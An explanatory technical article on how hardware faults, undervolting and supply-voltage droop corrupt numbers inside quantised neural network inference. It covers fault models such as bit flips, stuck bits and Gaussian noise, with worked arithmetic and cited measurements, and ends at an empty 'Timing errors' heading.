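# Testing neural network inference with simulated power fluctuations and hardware faults

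## How a chip runs a trained network, and what counts as a fault

A neural network is a program made up mostly of multiplications and additions, arranged in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by other numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes the sums to the next layer. Training sets the weights, and inference is running the trained network on new inputs without changing them. Inference happens on a physical chip, which may be in a data centre, a phone or a battery-powered sensor. If the chip's supply voltage dips for a moment, a memory cell wears out or a charged particle strikes a circuit, a number inside the network may differ from what the arithmetic should have given.

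Engineers would like to know how much this matters before they put a network into a car or a heart monitor. They usually find out by simulation: they corrupt some of the numbers on purpose, run the network and look at the answer. The question behind all of these tests is what a model does when its input is intact but the machine computing on it is not. (Adversarial examples, the better-known test of robustness, reverse this: the machine works perfectly and somebody has altered the input.)

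### One weight and one pixel

Training normally uses 32-bit floating-point numbers, which take a lot of energy to move and multiply. Before deployment, engineers often convert them to small integers, a step called quantisation. Nagel, Amjad and colleagues (2021) report in *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* that going from 32 bits to 8 reduces memory use by a factor of 4 and the computation needed for matrix multiplication by a factor of 16. 8-bit integers have become standard on microcontrollers, which often have less than 1 MB of memory, according to Liu and Paaßen (2026) in *16-bit Precision of Convolutional Neural Networks on Microcontroller Units for 8-bit Costs*.

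The conversion needs two constants: a scale S, which is the size of one integer step, and a zero-point Z, the integer that stands for zero. A real number x becomes the integer

q = clip(round(x / S + Z), −128, 127)

where "clip" means that anything beyond the limits takes the value of the nearest limit. Liu and Paaßen work through a case in which the real values lie between −1.0 and 3.0. Cutting that span into 256 steps gives S = 4/256 = 0.015625, and Z is −64. So −1.0 becomes −128 and 1.0 becomes 0. The value 3.0 would become 128, one more than 8 bits can hold, and the chip stores 127. To get back to the real value one computes S × (q − Z), the form that *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference* (2017) uses to run a whole network on integers.

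Suppose a pixel with the value 0.5 is multiplied by a weight of 0.25. With the constants above, the pixel becomes −32. Weights tend to spread evenly around zero, so engineers usually give them a zero-point of 0. With a scale of 1/128, the weight becomes 32.

Where these two bytes sit depends on the chip. Google's Tensor Processing Unit is an old but well-documented design. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes the version that went into Google's data centres in 2015. The weight starts in 8 GiB of DRAM, memory outside the processor chip that holds each bit as a small electric charge. The pixel is in a 24 MiB buffer of SRAM, faster memory on the processor itself that holds each bit in a loop of transistors. The weight moves through a queue into a register, a tiny store right next to a multiplier, and stays there while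 the inputs stream past. The multiplier is logic, meaning transistors that compute a result and store nothing.

Removing the pixel's zero-point gives −32 + 64 = 32, and 32 × 32 = 1,024. One step of this product is worth 1/64 × 1/128 = 1/8,192, so 1,024 stands for 0.125, which matches 0.5 × 0.25. The chip adds this product to many others in a register called an accumulator, which is 32 bits wide because a long sum of products of 8-bit numbers would overflow a narrower one. Suppose the total is 6,400, which stands for about 0.78.

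The chip then applies the activation function. A common one, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged, so 6,400 stays as it is. Finally, the chip converts the sum back to 8 bits. If the next layer uses steps of 1/32 and a zero-point of 0, the chip divides the sum by 256 and gets 25. It writes 25 back to the SRAM buffer as one input to the next layer. Values passed between layers in this way are called activations. A convolutional network of realistic size needs millions of these multiply-and-add operations.

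### What one wrong bit does

A bit flip changes a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0, and its effect depends heavily on which bit flips. In the accumulator holding 6,400, flipping the bit worth 8 changes the sum to 6,408, which still rounds to 25 after division by 256, so nothing downstream changes. If the bit worth 1,048,576 flips, the division gives 4,121, which the chip clips to 127, and the next layer receives about 4.0 instead of 0.78. If the top bit flips, the sum becomes negative and ReLU outputs zero.

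Jonckers, Vinck and colleagues (2024), in *Single-Event Upset Analysis of a Systolic Array based Deep Neural Network Accelerator*, measured this on a register-by-register simulation of a small accelerator that follows the same 8-bit path. They flipped one random bit per run, over 10 million runs. Rounding and ReLU removed the effect of many flips, but registers after the rounding step had less of this protection, and those at the very end had none. Flips in the 32-bit registers, which made up most of the design, caused the largest output errors, while flips in the 8-bit registers ahead of the accumulator mostly caused small ones. The inputs were random numbers distributed like those in a typical network, so the researchers measured errors in a layer's output, not how often a real network would give a wrong answer.

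An error in a weight can affect more outputs than an error in a sum. If the top bit of the example weight flips, 32 becomes −96, the total falls from 6,400 to 2,304, and the output falls from 25 to 9. A convolutional layer applies the same weight at every position in the image, so a single bad byte in memory can change many other outputs too.

Networks that run on 32-bit floating-point numbers have a different weak spot. Such a number has a sign bit, an 8-bit exponent that sets the power of two, and a 23-bit mantissa that supplies the digits; its value is normally ±1.mantissa × 2^(exponent − 127). Here is the same weight of 0.25 in both formats, after a single flip:

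| Format | Bit that flips | 0.25 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit integer, scale 1/128 | lowest | 0.258 |
| 8-bit integer, scale 1/128 | highest | −0.75 |
| 32-bit floating point | lowest of the mantissa | 0.25000003 |
| 32-bit floating point | highest of the mantissa | 0.375 |
| 32-bit floating point | sign | −0.25 |
| 32-bit floating point | highest of the exponent | about 8.5 × 10³⁷ |

Most trained weights are smaller than 2 in magnitude, so their highest exponent bit is 0. Flipping that bit to 1 multiplies the weight by 2¹²⁸. *Reliability of Deep Neural Networks* (Ruospo, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2025) forced single weight bits to 0 or 1 in a digit classifier and an object detector, and all the faults it rated unsafe were in exponent bits. The tests used only 37 digit images and seven scenes, but the result is consistent with the arithmetic.

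Quantisation also makes nearly every number slightly wrong, but a network's tolerance of rounding is weak evidence that it will tolerate bit flips. Rounding moves a value within the range by at most half a step, it does so identically on every run, and engineers can measure its effect before the device ships. A flip in the top bit of an 8-bit integer moves the value by 128 steps.

### Fault, error and failure

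People often use the words fault, error and failure loosely. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the usual definitions. A fault is the cause of an error, and here it means a physical disturbance or defect in the hardware. An error is the wrong value that the fault produces. A failure occurs when the service the system delivers departs from the correct one.

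This chain can stop at any step. A memory cell stuck at 0 does no harm while the bit it should hold is 0; Avižienis and colleagues call such a fault dormant. An error may also disappear because the program overwrites the bad value or never needs it, or because the hardware uses spare information to repair it. Google's chip, for instance, had error-correcting codes on its memories. Ruospo and colleagues point out that the extra circuitry may cost too much for cheap embedded devices, and that the codes don't help when several bits go wrong together.

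The chain also runs from one component to the next. If a voltage regulator lets the supply sag, it has failed, and its failure is an external fault for the chip it powers. Avižienis and colleagues list power transients among natural faults and power fluctuation among the physical means an intruder might use. The disturbance could be the same in both cases, but an attacker chooses it with a goal in mind.

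A neural network classifier mislabels some images even on fault-free hardware. Testers of hardware faults therefore usually compare the faulty run with a fault-free run of the same network on the same input, rather than with the true label. A fault that changes a wrong label to the right one still counts as a deviation.

### How long a fault lasts

Engineers sort hardware faults by duration. A transient fault happens once and passes; a particle strike is the textbook case. A permanent fault stays. Salami, Unsal and Kestelman (2018), in *On the Resilience of RTL NN Accelerators*, simulated both kinds, with permanent faults holding a bit at 0 or 1 for the whole run and transient faults flipping it for a few clock cycles, typically one. Intermittent faults lie in between. They come and go at the same spot, often in bursts, because the hardware there is marginal, and a change in temperature,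 voltage or clock speed can switch them on or off. (Avižienis and colleagues use "intermittent" more broadly, for transient physical faults and hard-to-reproduce design bugs together. Hardware papers mostly keep to the narrower sense.)

Power problems can fall into more than one of these classes. A brief dip in the supply voltage is a transient disturbance, but recurring dips may expose the same marginal circuit each time, which looks intermittent. Salami and colleagues name extremely low-voltage operation as a source of permanent faults, though "permanent" here may mean only that the faults last as long as the voltage stays low.

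An error can last much longer than the fault that caused it. A particle strike is over almost at once, but if it flips a bit in a stored weight, every inference uses the wrong weight until something rewrites that memory. If the strike hits an accumulator instead, it corrupts only one sum.

The number of errors that occur at once also matters. Jonckers and colleagues estimated 2.82 × 10⁻⁷ upsets per one-bit register cell per day in geostationary orbit. For the largest design they simulated, with 4,648 such cells, that comes to about one upset every two years, so injecting one flip at a time was reasonable. A drop in supply voltage can affect many circuits at once, which makes single-flip injection much harder to justify for power fluctuations.

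### Four outcomes

Suppose a camera's network gives "pedestrian" a score of 0.81 on healthy hardware, and a fault then occurs during inference. The error may disappear before the last layer and leave every score unchanged, in which case engineers call the fault masked. Or the scores may shift, with "pedestrian" falling to, say, 0.78 but still ranking first. That wouldn't affect a device that acts only on the top label, but a device that brakes only when the score is above 0.80 would not brake.

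The third possibility is that the network outputs "road sign" without a crash or a warning. An unreported wrong result like this is called silent data corruption, and most of the research is about it because the rest of the system acts on the answer. Definitions vary. *ISimDL* (2023), a paper on speeding up fault simulations, equates silent data corruption with errors that are both undetectable and unrecoverable. Ruospo and colleagues call a classifier fault unsafe if the top label changes or if its confidence moves by more than 5%, so a drop from 0.81 to 0.70 with the right label would count. Rates from papers with different definitions can't be compared without some adjustment.

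Finally, a fault may leave the device without a usable answer because the program crashes, hangs or finishes too late. Faults in control circuits, instructions and memory addresses can cause this. Control took up 2% of the area of Google's chip, but it takes up much more of a general-purpose processor. A microcontroller that runs the network on its ordinary processor core is therefore probably more prone to crashes, although area is only a rough guide to where faults land. A crash is at least visible, and a simple timer can restart the device.

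### Causing faults on purpose

Natural faults are too rare and scattered to study by waiting for them, so engineers cause faults deliberately, a practice called fault injection. It is much older than its use on neural networks. In the 1970s testers shorted connections on circuit boards to see how the system reacted. Later they bombarded parts of boards with radiation, and then found that software could imitate many of the same effects by overwriting a value in memory or a register. With each method, the tester chooses the kind of fault, the place and the time, and compares the run with a fault-free one. Ruospo and colleagues tested one fault at a time, removing each before they injected the next. A single layer of their small digit classifier had over 205 million possible stuck bits, too many to test, so they drew a random sample of 9,604. Jonckers and colleagues acknowledge that radiation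 tests on real chips are the most realistic form of injection, but these tests take a long time and often reveal little about how an error moved through the circuit. In a simulation, testers can follow the error step by step, but the results depend on the fault model, the rule that determines which values go wrong, how, how often and for how long.

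## How a change in supply voltage becomes a wrong number

To simulate a power disturbance in software, testers need to know which values a low supply voltage corrupts, and that depends on the kind of circuit. Logic slows down and may deliver its result too late. Memory cells flip or fail to store a new value. Analog circuits, which compute with continuous currents and voltages instead of bits, produce a somewhat inaccurate result.

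### Why designers lower the voltage at all

Omidi, Tahmasivand and colleagues give the usual formula for a chip's power in *Faults That Fortify* (2026):

P = a × C × V² × f + I × V

The first term is dynamic power, which is used to switch transistors on and off. Here a is the share of the circuit that switches in each clock cycle, C is the electrical capacitance being charged, V is the supply voltage and f is the clock frequency. The second term is leakage power, which comes from a current I that flows even when nothing switches. Dynamic power varies with the square of the voltage, so a 10% cut in voltage reduces it by 19%. Slowing the clock also lowers power, but each inference then takes longer and needs the same switching energy. Lowering the voltage reduces that energy, so each inference drains a battery less.

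Manufacturers set the nominal voltage well above what most chips need, to cover the weakest chips and the worst operating conditions. Deliberately running a chip below this voltage is called undervolting. Salami, Onural and colleagues (2020), in *An Experimental Study of Reduced-Voltage Operation in Modern FPGAs*, tried it on three copies of a board with an FPGA, a chip whose circuits a user can reconfigure after manufacture. They ran five image classifiers and found that removing the manufacturer's margin gave 2.6 times as many operations per watt with no loss of accuracy. The square law alone would have given 2.2 times, so leakage probably fell as well. Savings of this size help explain why designers are willing to go near the voltage at which errors begin.

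### Logic: the right answer, too late

Between two ticks of the clock, a signal has to pass through a chain of logic gates and settle before a register stores it. The time t that this takes depends on the voltage roughly as

t ∝ V / (V − Vth)^α, and the circuit works only if t ≤ T

where T is the clock period, 1/f. Vth is the threshold voltage, at which a transistor starts to conduct properly, and α is an exponent that Omidi and colleagues put between 1 and 2. As V approaches Vth, the denominator shrinks towards zero and the delay grows very quickly.

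Take Vth = 0.35 V and α = 1.3, values chosen only for illustration, and let the supply fall by 10%, from 0.90 V to 0.81 V:

- At 0.90 V, the expression is 0.90 / 0.55^1.3 = 1.958.
- At 0.81 V, it is 0.81 / 0.46^1.3 = 2.223.

The path is now about 13.5% slower. If it used 90% of the clock period before, it now needs 102% and misses the clock edge, but if it used 85%, it now needs 96.5% and still works. The slowdown also depends on the starting voltage. If the voltage instead fell by the same 0.09 V from 0.59 V to 0.50 V, the path would slow by about 56% in either case.

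When a signal is late, the register stores whatever is on its wires at the clock edge, which may be the old value or a partly updated one. This is called a timing error. It depends on the data as well as the circuit's speed, because a path that doesn't have to switch in a given cycle can't be late.

In an adder, the top bits are usually the last to settle because carries move from right to left, as in addition on paper. Adding 1 to 127 (01111111) should give 128 (10000000), but the carry has to travel through seven positions. If the clock ticks when only the lowest four bits have settled, the register stores 01110000, which is 112. Real adders use shortcuts to move carries faster, but the top bits still tend to settle last.

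Maras, Chaidos and colleagues found this pattern in a detailed simulation of a 2-nanometre chip (*Adapting DNNs to Embrace Voltage Scaling Induced Errors via Accumulation-Aware Quantization*, 2026). The chip has a grid of 32 × 32 multiply-and-add units, with 8-bit weights and activations and 24-bit accumulators. The slowest paths ran through the accumulators' adders, and when all transistors were treated as identical, the timing errors fell almost entirely in the top seven of the 24 bits. The lowest of those seven is worth 131,072, so a flip in any of them would cause an error far larger than the total of 6,400 in the earlier example.

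Real transistors vary in threshold voltage, and when Maras and colleagues included a pessimistic but realistic spread, errors appeared as far down as the 12th bit. Switching from 8-bit to 4-bit weights and activations hardly changed the probability of an error, presumably because the accumulator, not the multiplier, was the slow part of the circuit. On a real undervolted GPU, however, Omidi and colleagues saw nearly all flips in the mantissas of floating-point numbers, so errors don't always occur in the high-order bits.

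A slower clock gives late signals time to arrive, so timing errors can be avoided at the cost of speed. For the simulated 2-nanometre grid, the cost was as follows:

| Supply voltage | Highest clock, identical transistors | Highest clock, with threshold spread | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 V | 2.8 GHz | not given | 532 mW |
| 0.7 V (nominal) | 2.1 GHz | not given | 254 mW |
| 0.5 V | 1.3 GHz | 1.0 GHz | about 90 mW |
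| 0.4 V | 0.6 GHz | 0.4 GHz | about 20 mW |

Lowering the supply voltage from 0.7 V to 0.5 V would cut power from 254 mW to about 130 mW by the square law alone. Much of the remaining saving comes from the slower clock. The spread in threshold voltage slows the whole grid because all the units share one clock, which can run only as fast as the slowest unit allows.

Salami and colleagues made the same trade on real boards. At 540 mV, where their classifiers otherwise gave random answers, lowering the clock from 333 to 200 MHz restored full accuracy. The boards did 70% as much work per second as at their lowest safe voltage and used 56% as much power. Between 34°C and 52°C, a warmer chip was also more accurate at the same low voltage, because circuits in recent technologies speed up slightly as they heat.

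### Memory: cells with a preferred value

An SRAM cell holds its bit in a loop of two inverters, circuits that turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. Each inverter's output feeds the other's input, so one side of the loop sits at 1 and the other at 0. In *MATIC* (2017), Kim, Howe and colleagues explain how a low supply voltage can change the bit when the cell is read. The transistors in the two halves are never manufactured quite equal, which gives every cell a preferred value. To read the cell, the chip charges two wires and connects one to each side. Current then flows from one wire into the side at 0, and a transistor in the cell has to drain it. At a low supply voltage, this transistor may be too weak. The voltage on that side then rises, the inverters switch, and the cell settles at its preferred value.

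Later reads return the same wrong bit because the mismatch that caused the flip is still there. If the correct value is the one the cell tends to flip to, the fault is present but causes no error.

This mechanism explains why a cell that fails at one voltage also fails at lower ones, because the mismatch is fixed at manufacture and the margin for tolerating it shrinks as the voltage drops. It also explains why errors increase so quickly. Each cell has its own minimum voltage. If these minimums follow a bell curve across a large memory, about 3 cells in 100,000 fail when the supply is four standard deviations above the average minimum, about 1 in 740 at three, and about 1 in 44 at two. Each equal step down in voltage multiplies the number of errors, so engineers describe the rise as exponential, though the curve has to flatten once most cells have failed.

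Kim and colleagues measured read errors at reduced supply voltage on their own 65-nanometre chip, which had 9 KB of SRAM rated for 0.9 V. The first errors appeared at 0.53 V, and at about 0.4 V every read failed. A larger memory would probably start to fail at a higher voltage, because it is more likely to contain an unusually bad cell.

*A Timing Yield Model for SRAM Cells in Sub/Near-threshold Voltages* (2022) compares four kinds of failure in simulated 28-nanometre cells: a read may flip the cell, a write may fail, an access may be too slow, or an idle cell may lose its bit. At one of the low voltages it covers, 72% of writes failed and 15% of accesses were too slow, but only about 7 reads in a million flipped a cell. No idle cells lost their bits at any of the voltages. So the most common failure depends on the design, which matters because a slower clock can fix slow accesses but can't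 stop a read from flipping a cell.

The measurements that matter most for later simulations come from 32 SRAM arrays in 14-nanometre technology, each with 512 × 64 cells, or about a million cells in all. *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* (Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues, 2021) takes them from earlier hardware work and expresses voltage as a fraction of Vmin, the lowest voltage at which the measurements showed no errors. Its curve therefore shows how fast errors grow below Vmin, but not the actual voltage at which they begin. The average bit error rate rises exponentially as the voltage falls, and bits that fail at one voltage also fail at lower ones.

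Within an array, the bad cells are usually scattered as if at random, and Stutz and colleagues base their random bit error model on this pattern. They also show a chip whose errors instead line up along columns of the memory. *BERRY* (2023), a paper on low-voltage hardware for autonomous systems, reports that the errors persist through repeated reads and writes and that their positions differ from chip to chip. Running the same inference twice on the same cells is therefore a poor way to detect these errors, because both runs would use the same wrong weights.

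Common error-correcting codes also become unreliable at high error rates, because they can repair only one wrong bit per word. Stutz and colleagues calculate that at a bit error rate of 1%, a 64-bit word has a 13.5% chance of containing two or more wrong bits.

### Analog and spiking circuits: no bit to flip

Some chips save energy by adding up products as electrical currents inside the memory array. A converter then turns each analog sum into a digital number by comparing it with steps of a reference voltage. *ReVolt* (2026) models a sag in the supply voltage, which also lowers the reference. The steps move closer together, and the converter may output a neighbouring value. In simulations with ResNet18, an image classifier, accuracy dropped sharply once the sag passed a certain depth. Converters with more bits degraded faster because their steps were narrower to begin with.

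Spiking neural networks built from analog neurons rely even more directly on analog quantities. Each neuron collects charge from incoming pulses, called spikes, until its voltage reaches a threshold, then sends out its own spike and resets. The timing and number of spikes carry the information, so anything that shifts the threshold or the size of a spike changes the computation without flipping a bit.

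*Fault Injection Attacks in Spiking Neural Networks and Countermeasures* and a shorter paper by the same group, *Analysis of Power-Oriented Fault Injection Attacks on Spiking Neural Networks* (Nagarajan, Li and colleagues, 2022), study this in two stages. In the first, the researchers ran circuit simulations of two common neuron designs in 65-nanometre technology, both with a threshold of 0.5 V, and varied the supply by 20% above and below its nominal 1 V. The input spikes, nominally 200 nanoamperes, shrank to 136 at 0.8 V and grew to 264 at 1.2 V, a change of 32% either way. The thresholds moved by 17% to 18%. One design uses the switching point of an inverter as its threshold, and the other derives its threshold from the supply through a pair of resistors, so both thresholds change almost in proportion to the supply.

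For the second stage, the group put changes of about this size into a software model of a spiking network that reads handwritten digits. It had 100 excitatory neurons, which respond to the image, and 100 inhibitory neurons, which suppress competing responses. Without faults its accuracy was 75.92%. The worst losses were:

| What the simulation changed | Largest loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| Size of input spikes only | 1.9% |
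| Thresholds of all excitatory neurons, 20% lower | 7.32% |
| Thresholds of all inhibitory neurons, 20% lower | 84.52% |
| Thresholds of both layers, 20% lower | 85.65% |
| Whole supply, affecting spikes and thresholds together | 84.93% |

These must be relative losses, because a network at 75.92% can't lose 85.65 percentage points. Losing 85.65% of its accuracy leaves about 11%, hardly better than guessing among ten digits. A lower supply voltage weakens the input spikes, which delays firing, but it also lowers the thresholds, which speeds it up. The last row suggests that the two effects don't cancel.

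The group applied the changes while the network was learning, so the losses show the effect of training on a bad supply, not how a dip during inference would affect a properly trained network. The baseline was also weak for such an easy task, and the two papers report different numbers of training images for it, 1,000 in the shorter paper and 60,000 in the longer one.

The circuit results show that sensitivity to supply voltage depends partly on the neuron's design. When Nagarajan and colleagues enlarged one transistor in the inverter-based neuron, the neuron's threshold fell by 5% at 0.8 V instead of 18%. The change reduced the accuracy loss from 85.65% to 3.49% but increased power consumption by 25%.

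### Safe, critical and crash regions

A digital chip's behaviour passes through three regions as its voltage falls. *Using Undervolting as an on-Device Defense Against Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks* (Majumdar, Samavatian and colleagues, 2021) calls them safe, critical and crash. In the safe region, the chip makes no errors. Other papers call the part of this region below the nominal voltage the guardband. In the critical region, the chip keeps running but produces some wrong values. In the crash region, it stops responding.

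Salami and colleagues lowered the supply of the computing logic on their FPGA boards. *Power and Accuracy of Multi-Layer Perceptrons (MLPs) under Reduced-voltage FPGA BRAMs Operation* (2020) does the same for the on-chip memory of older boards, including two called VC707 and KC705-B:

| Circuit on the lowered supply | Nominal | Lowest safe voltage | Lowest voltage before a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
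| Computing logic, average of three boards | 0.85 V | 0.57 V | 0.54 V |
| Memory, VC707 | 1.00 V | 0.59 V | 0.54 V |
| Memory, KC705-B | 1.00 V | 0.56 V | 0.54 V |

For the logic, the critical region spans only 30 mV, below a safe region of 280 mV. The lowest safe voltage also differed by 31 mV between three supposedly identical boards, so a setting that is safe on one could leave another close to crashing. Majumdar and colleagues conclude that each device needs to be measured individually after manufacture, by running a self-test while lowering the voltage step by step. The crash voltage also depends on the program. Salami and colleagues' boards crashed at 555 mV instead of 540 mV when running a pruned network, one with its less useful connections removed.

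A crash can limit the number of silent errors. Just before it crashed, the VC707's memory had about 335 faults per megabit, which reduced a small classifier's accuracy by 3.46%. The KC705-B had 37 faults per megabit, and accuracy fell by 0.28%. *Exceeding Conservative Limits* (2020) reports 652 faults per megabit for the VC707, but even that is a bit error rate of only about 0.06%. These boards crash before reaching an error rate of 1%, so a simulation at that rate would not describe them. It could still describe other hardware, such as the chip that Kim and colleagues built, which kept working with far more memory faults.

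A change in supply voltage may first crash something unrelated to the neural network. On the board that Majumdar and colleagues used, the processor that scheduled the work shared a supply with the accelerator. The processor crashed frequently within the critical region, which was only about 12 mV wide, so they had to inject bit flips into the multipliers to get controlled errors.

### Undervolting, droop and loss of power

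The measurements above mostly concern a steady voltage, which produces a stable pattern of errors. The same weak memory cells fail on every inference, and the same slow paths fail whenever the data make them switch. An engineer can map these errors in advance, at least for one chip at one voltage and temperature.

A voltage droop is a brief, unintended fall, and the chip often causes it itself by suddenly drawing more current. Yuzawa and Tomizuka (2026), in *Mitigating Compiler Fusion-Induced Power Bursts in Mobile NPU Inference*, describe the fall as

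ΔV ≈ R × I + L × dI/dt

where R and L are the resistance and inductance of the wiring between the source and the chip, I is the current, and dI/dt is how fast the current changes. Suppose R is 0.01 ohm, L is 0.1 nanohenry, and the current rises from 2 to 4 amperes in 4 nanoseconds. (These numbers are again only illustrative.) At the end of the rise the resistance accounts for 40 mV and the inductance for 50 mV. Together they make 90 mV, enough to take a 0.90 V supply down to the 0.81 V of the worked example. Once the current stops rising, the 50 mV disappears and the path that missed its tick is fast enough again.

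Logic that is active during those few nanoseconds may produce timing errors. Most of the memory is probably safer, because cells that aren't being read or written can hold their bits at lower voltages. But a cell that flips during the droop keeps the wrong value after the voltage recovers. The errors also depend on what the network is doing at the time. Yuzawa and Tomizuka measured the current in a Sony phone while its neural network processor ran an image classifier. The compiler had merged many layers into one large block, which drew a burst of up to 3.12 amperes. Splitting the block reduced the peak to 1.94 amperes and made inference about 4% slower. A burst tied to one block will recur with every image, so the droop may repeatedly affect the same layers.

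As far as the study shows, the phone didn't give wrong answers. When the researchers lowered its supply voltage, its protection circuits slowed the processor down, and at about 3.22 V (measured at the phone's battery input, not inside the chip) the phone came close to shutting down. Models with a higher peak current triggered the slowdown at a higher voltage, by roughly 0.15 V per extra ampere, though the models differed in other ways too. In a commercial device with working protection, a voltage droop may therefore first show up as a late answer.

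A complete loss of power erases SRAM, DRAM and registers, including half-finished sums, activations and any weights held there. The device has to reload its weights from permanent storage, such as flash memory, then restart the inference or continue from a saved intermediate result if it has one. This usually causes a missing answer rather than a wrong one. But the answer can be wrong if the device loses power while saving its progress and later resumes from the incomplete copy without detecting the error.

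## How power disturbances and faults are represented in software

A fault model has to specify where errors occur, how large and frequent they are, how long they last, and whether the same values go wrong again on the next input. *Special Session* (2021), a paper on the reliability of AI chips, lists four kinds of physical hazard: manufacturing differences between transistors, noise and droop in the supply voltage, ageing, and radiation. According to *Applying Reinforcement Learning to Protect Deep Neural Networks from Soft Errors*, testers commonly represent faults in software as bit flips, bits stuck at 0 or 1, or Gaussian noise (random errors that follow a bell curve). The same line of code can therefore represent a cosmic ray in one study and a weak memory cell in another, with only the error rate and duration differing.

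| Fault model | Physical event | What changes, and by how much | Unit of the rate | Same errors on the next input? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single bit flip | Particle strike | One bit; the size depends on its place value | One per run | Only if the bit belongs to a stored weight |
| Random bit flips | Weak memory cells at low voltage | Any stored bit; 1 to 128 steps in an 8-bit integer | Per bit | Yes, in weights, for one chip at one voltage |
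| Stuck-at-0, stuck-at-1 | Broken circuit, or a cell that can hold only one value | One bit or a whole weight; nothing if the value was right anyway | Per cell | Same places, but the data decide whether there is an error |
| Timing error | Logic too slow during droop or undervolting | The result of an operation, sometimes in several bits | Per operation | No, it depends on the data |
| Additive Gaussian noise | Noise when an analog chip reads its memory | Every value, by a similar amount | Standard deviation σ | No for reading, yes for errors in writing |
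| Multiplicative Gaussian noise | Imprecise writing or computing in an analog chip | Every value, in proportion to its size | σ as a fraction of the value | Yes for writing, no for computing |
| Noise on the input | Usually a noisy sensor | Every pixel | σ | No |

### One flipped bit

Testers usually simulate a particle strike by flipping one random bit, running the network once and restoring the bit. But a flip in a stored weight should stay in place for later inputs, until the device would have reloaded its weights.

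Each run contains exactly one flip, so the result is the chance of a wrong label given a flip. Multiplying this chance by how often flips occur gives the failure rate. Suppose one flip in 200 changes the label, and the chip has one flip every two years, as the largest design of Jonckers and colleagues would in orbit. A wrong label would then occur about once in 400 years, as long as each flip affects only one inference.

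The size of the error depends on the number format. Signed integers normally use two's complement, in which the top bit of an 8-bit number counts as −128 instead of +128. A weight of 64 is 01000000. Flipping the lowest bit gives 01000001, which is 65. Flipping the top bit, the sign bit, gives 11000000, which is −128 + 64 = −64. The effect of this 128-step jump on the real weight depends on the scale. The weight moves by about 1 if the 256 steps cover −1 to 1, but only by about 0.1 if they cover −0.1 to 0.1.

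In 32-bit floating point, flipping the top exponent bit of 0.5 multiplies it by 2¹²⁸, giving about 1.7 × 10³⁸. The same flip turns 1.0 into infinity, because its stored exponent changes from 127 (01111111) to all ones, a pattern the format reserves for infinity and invalid results. Multiplying an infinite weight by an input of zero gives "not a number", and any sum that includes this result also becomes "not a number". A tester has to decide beforehand whether such a run counts as a wrong label or a visible failure, since a program could easily check for these values.

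### Random flips at a rate p

Stutz and colleagues give the most explicit definition of bit errors in low-voltage memory. Each bit of every quantised weight flips with the same probability p, independently of the others. Within one memory array, any bit that flips at one value of p also flips at every higher value.

A simple way to simulate bit errors caused by low voltage is to give each bit a fixed random number between 0 and 1 and flip the bits whose number is below the error rate p. Raising p from 0.1% to 1% then keeps the old errors and adds new ones, just as lowering the voltage would. At a given p, the same bits flip for every input. To simulate a different chip, the tester draws a new set of random numbers.

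One million 8-bit weights contain 8 million bits. At p = 0.01%, the expected number of flips is 800, and most simulated chips will have between about 740 and 860. At p = 1%, the expected number is 80,000.

The same model gives the earlier figure of 13.5% for 64-bit words that common error-correcting codes can't repair. At p = 1%, a word has no wrong bits with probability 0.99⁶⁴ = 52.6% and exactly one with probability 64 × 0.01 × 0.99⁶³ = 34.0%, so about 13.5% of words have two or more. The million weights fill 125,000 such words, and nearly 17,000 of them would stay wrong. At p = 0.01%, the same code would fail on only two or three words, so a test at this rate represents a chip without error correction.

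Stutz and colleagues apply the model to activations and inputs too, because the chip keeps these in the same kind of memory. They acknowledge that real cells may flip more easily from 1 to 0 than from 0 to 1, or fail along rows and columns. They leave this out because it would require measuring each chip, and a network tuned to a few measured memories might not work on others. (They also define a separate model in which an adversary chooses the bits.)

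### Stuck bits

A stuck-at fault holds a bit at 0 or 1 regardless of what the chip writes to it. Broken connections are the traditional cause, but Gran Tejero and Valero, who study an accelerator for convolutional networks, also classify faults that occur below the safe voltage as permanent.

If the top bit of the 8-bit weight 64 (01000000) is stuck at 1, the chip reads −64, but if it is stuck at 0, the value doesn't change. For a weight of −3 (11111101), a top bit stuck at 1 has no effect, while one stuck at 0 gives 125. When ones and zeros are equally common, about half of all stuck bits hold the correct value at any moment. A memory with 0.02% of its cells stuck therefore has a bit error rate of about 0.01%, so a rate reported in stuck cells will be roughly twice the same memory's rate reported in wrong bits.

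For stored weights, stuck bits and permanently flipped bits differ only in how many bits end up corrupted. The difference matters more for activations, because each image puts new values in the same cells. A stuck cell corrupts a value only when the correct bit differs from the stuck one, whereas the flip model corrupts every value stored there. Many activations are also zero after ReLU, so if the zero-point is 0, as in the earlier example, cells stuck at 0 would often have no effect and cells stuck at 1 would do most of the damage.

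### What a rate of 1% means

Two papers can report the same rate and test very different things. Debnath, Guha and colleagues (2026), in *RAPID-DNN*, for example, use a rate per element: their injector selects each weight or activation with a given probability and flips exactly one bit in each one it selects. Here is what 1% would do to a million 8-bit weights under three definitions:

| Meaning of "1%" | Wrong bits | Wrong weights | Wrong top bits |
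|---|---|---|---|
| Each bit flips with probability 1% | 80,000 | about 77,300 | 10,000 |
| Each cell is stuck with probability 1% | about 40,000 | about 39,300 | about 5,000 |
| Each weight has a 1% chance of one random flip | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,250 |

The last column probably matters most, because flips in the top bits cause the largest errors. A network that keeps its accuracy at a flip rate of 1% per weight has tolerated only 1/8 as many top-bit flips as one that keeps it at 1% per bit. With 32-bit numbers, the fraction would be 1/32.

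At low rates, dividing the rate per weight by the number of bits gives the equivalent rate per bit, so 1% per 8-bit weight corresponds to 0.125% per bit. This does not work at high rates. A rate of 10% per bit corrupts 57% of the weights, many of them in several bits, and no rate per weight with a single flip each can reproduce that. The choice of bit also matters. Debnath and colleagues can restrict flips to the lowest bits, the high-order bits or the sign bit. A rate of 1% per weight on sign bits alone gives 10,000 top-bit flips, as many as in the first row.

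### Timing errors

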